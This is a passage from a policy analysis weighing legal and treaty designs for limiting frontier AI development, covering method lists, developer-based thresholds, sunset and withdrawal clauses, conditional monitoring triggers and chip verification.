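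Functional rules work best for finished products, where inspectors can observe what a system does. They work less well for research, because a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training and researchers often can't say what a new method will make possible. For example, a ban on image generators that undress people is fairly easy to apply, but a ban on research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence requires predicting what the research will lead to.

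### Permit some methods or forbid others

A list of permitted training methods, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, makes inspection easier but delays every harmless new method until officials approve it. A list of forbidden methods avoids that delay, but it also allows dangerous new methods until officials recognise them.

Suppose researchers invent 40 methods a year, two of which are dangerous. Officials take three months to approve a harmless method under a permitted list, and six months to notice and forbid a dangerous one under a forbidden list. The permitted list then causes 114 method-months of unnecessary delay (38 × 3), while the forbidden list allows 12 method-months of danger (2 × 6). Ignoring inspection costs, the permitted list is better only if a month of danger does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a month of delay. That threshold would fall to about 3.2 if officials could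 approve harmless methods in one month, so hiring more reviewers could be one of the cheapest ways to improve a permitted list.

Governments could allow only approved methods in large training runs and forbid a few specific methods everywhere else. Mistakes are most dangerous in large runs, and their developers can best tolerate a delay. However, a researcher could develop a dangerous method in small runs before any inspector saw it.

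The best evidence about forbidden lists comes from the ozone treaty, which took 29 years to cover HFCs. A treaty on AI methods would have to add new methods to its list faster than that. No comparable evidence exists for a list of permitted AI training methods.

### Regulate large developers

Most compute thresholds apply to a model, so lawyers have to decide what counts as a new model and which computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these questions by regulating the company rather than the model. Their illustrative law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

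A covered company might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or using, whether or not an updated product was legally a new model. The law could also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of a powerful training method or a group of small models working together.

American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies for similar reasons. Their products change quickly, and a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures. AI services are more like banking than medicines, since a company can alter a model or its safeguards at any time.

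Small firms would save the most, because they would have no duties under the law. Regulators would also save effort, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. A test based on research spending would also cover the well-funded new companies that a revenue test exempts.

A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, such as by splitting $1.2 billion into $400 million for each of three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. This would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

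The objection about small firms is more serious. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $56 million, so a company could do 17 in a year without reaching $1 billion if computing were its only research expense. It could also build a dangerous specialised model for much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

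The law could cover any company that spends $1 billion or has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. This would catch more developers than a spending threshold alone, but it would revive some arguments about how to measure compute. Requiring both conditions would cost less but miss more developers. The case for a company-based trigger rests mainly on legal reasoning and a comparison with financial regulation, so it supports the claim that the rule would be workable more than the claim that it would prevent harm.

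### Plan for revision and exit

Drafters can start with a narrower rule if they know officials can widen it quickly. MIRI's draft allows emergency changes that lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve them. This lets officials respond quickly to a dangerous discovery without having permanent power to expand the ban. The risk is that one country could let a change lapse because the discovery was its own.

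Ordinary revisions also need to be frequent. Heim and Koessler would have officials review a compute threshold at least every couple of months, while a treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute available under a fixed threshold can grow by a factor of 3 between annual reviews but only 1.2 between reviews two months apart. However, frequent changes make planning harder for developers, because a model that was legal when a company began designing it might be illegal by the time training starts.

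Officials should also be able to loosen a rule. Heim and Koessler note that regulators might raise a threshold if they learn that models of that size are harmless or if society becomes better at defending itself. A revision clause that only allowed stricter rules would keep some costs in place after they were no longer justified.

#### When to lift a limit

Finke studied how states might end an agreement that limits training compute, assuming that the NATO countries and China had signed it. None of the earlier treaties in the study, which covered nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, says exactly what would have to happen for its purpose to be complete. They deal mainly with members that want to leave early. Finke graded several possible conditions for lifting an AI limit:

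| Condition | Follows the real risk | Easy to verify | Protects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
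| Enough progress in safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show the difficulty. A fixed time limit, or sunset clause, is easy to verify and familiar to diplomats, and it ensures that a mistaken rule will expire unless governments renew it. But the danger might still exist when the rule expires, and developers who expect the limit to end could spend the final year preparing for a burst of training.

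Progress in safety follows the real risk most closely, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment where testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful answers in ten test cases. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing the first round of testing had been the condition for lifting a limit, governments would have lifted it too early.

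A lack of accidents is also weak evidence, because the more powerful systems the agreement forbids might behave differently from those in use. Someone who wanted the limit to continue could even cause incidents on purpose.

Finke proposes delaying the decision. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after an extraordinary event with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. That notice period is fairly short, since about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

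This plan doesn't require governments to define safe AI before they know enough, but a fixed compute limit might not stay effective for five years. In the earlier example, MIRI's ceiling lasted only 2 to 4.2 years if methods became three to ten times as efficient each year. Governments would need to lower the limit, or restrict research, well before they discussed ending the agreement.

Withdrawal clauses make a treaty easier to sign, but also to leave. The United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and many governments still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fixed term doesn't guarantee cooperation either. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, two days before it was due to expire in February 2021, but Russia later suspended its participation. Finke would leave out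 the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

### Monitor first and restrict at a trigger

Governments could start monitoring AI now and impose restrictions only if the danger reaches a stated level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty of this kind. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

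Delaying restrictions until monitoring detects a danger can save a lot if the danger arrives late. Suppose monitoring costs 10 a year and restrictions cost 100. Doing both for ten years would cost 1,100, while monitoring throughout and restricting AI only from the seventh year would cost 500. If officials recognised the danger a year late, the total would fall to 400, but there would be a year without protection.

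The choice of trigger is therefore more important than the saving. Deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" takes a lot of judgement, and companies and governments with money at stake would put pressure on the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model can do well on a test of dangerous knowledge without being dangerous in practice. For example, a model that answers biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade officials to act, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help.

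Such trials are slow, so the treaty must also specify what happens while the evidence is unclear. Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide positive evidence that a model is safe. This would stop more models, both dangerous and harmless, than a rule requiring officials to prove danger. The burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold, because evidence about new models is usually incomplete.

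A trigger is also useless if governments can't enforce the restrictions when it is reached. Scher and colleagues expect that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years, so governments that started work only when the trigger was reached would probably be too late. The Institute for Progress reports that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical ways to verify how AI chips are used. It warns that, without better tools, an attempt to slow particular kinds of AI research could turn into a general pause.

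The institute's plan for preparing those tools includes a competition in which teams receive real computing clusters, make mock agreements about how to use them and win prizes for cheating without being caught. The institute also wants a pilot data centre whose owner could prove what every chip was doing. These projects would cost much less than a restriction on AI development, and the equipment could also help companies check one another's security promises. They are still only plans, so they provide no evidence yet that the tools would work against a hostile government.

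### A test for low-regret rules

In Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the institute used five criteria to choose its 23 recommendations for dealing with AI systems that do AI research. A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
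3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
5. avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

Monitoring with a conditional trigger does best on the third criterion, because most of its burdens begin only when the danger appears. A two-stage test does well on the first, since it restricts few harmless models. Company-based rules spare small firms, but they could breach the fourth criterion if careful domestic companies had to compete with careless foreign ones. A permitted list does badly on the first and fifth, because it delays harmless methods and gives officials power over what researchers may try. A sunset clause reduces the risk from that power by making officials ask for it again.

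These criteria focus much more on the regret of acting unnecessarily than on the regret of acting too late. Scher and colleagues want an early halt because they expect a later one to be harder. AI could begin to speed up its own development, chips could spread to more places, and the supply chain could become less concentrated. Their draft would fail the first criterion because it blocks many harmless training runs, but they would consider a late trigger a much worse mistake.

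The two sides disagree most about hardware. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead through stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more electricity and faster data centre construction. It argues that a larger lead would give the country more time and more leverage over China. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement. From their point of view, more data centres would mean more chips to inspect and a faster race if an agreement collapsed. Export controls could also make China less willing to open its facilities to American inspectors.

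Both call for governments to track AI chips, improve intelligence about foreign data centres and develop better ways to verify what chips are doing. Installing verification equipment in new data centres from the start would reduce the conflict over construction, because a later agreement could then cover them more quickly.

No government has used any of these design choices in a binding limit on AI development. In the table, "moderate" evidence means that a similar rule has worked in another field or that an existing AI law already uses part of the idea.

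| Choice | Cost saved | Coverage risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then tests | Testing most models and restricting harmless large ones | Small dangerous models and failed tests | Moderate for running the system, weak for finding danger |
| Definition by function or outcome | Frequent redrafting and compulsory methods | Abilities that nobody can measure in time | Moderate for products, weak for research |
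| List of permitted methods | Inspectors' time | New methods developed in small runs | Weak |
| List of forbidden methods | Delays to harmless inventions | Dangerous methods not yet on the list | Moderate, from the ozone treaty |
| Rules for large developers | Compliance by small firms and disputes over what a model is | Dangerous work at small firms | Moderate for feasibility, weak for reducing harm |
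| Revision, sunset and exit clauses | Restrictions that outlast their purpose | Expiry or withdrawal while the danger remains | Moderate for treaty terms, weak for deciding when AI is safe |
| Early monitoring with a conditional trigger | Restrictions before they are needed | Recognising the danger too late | Weak |
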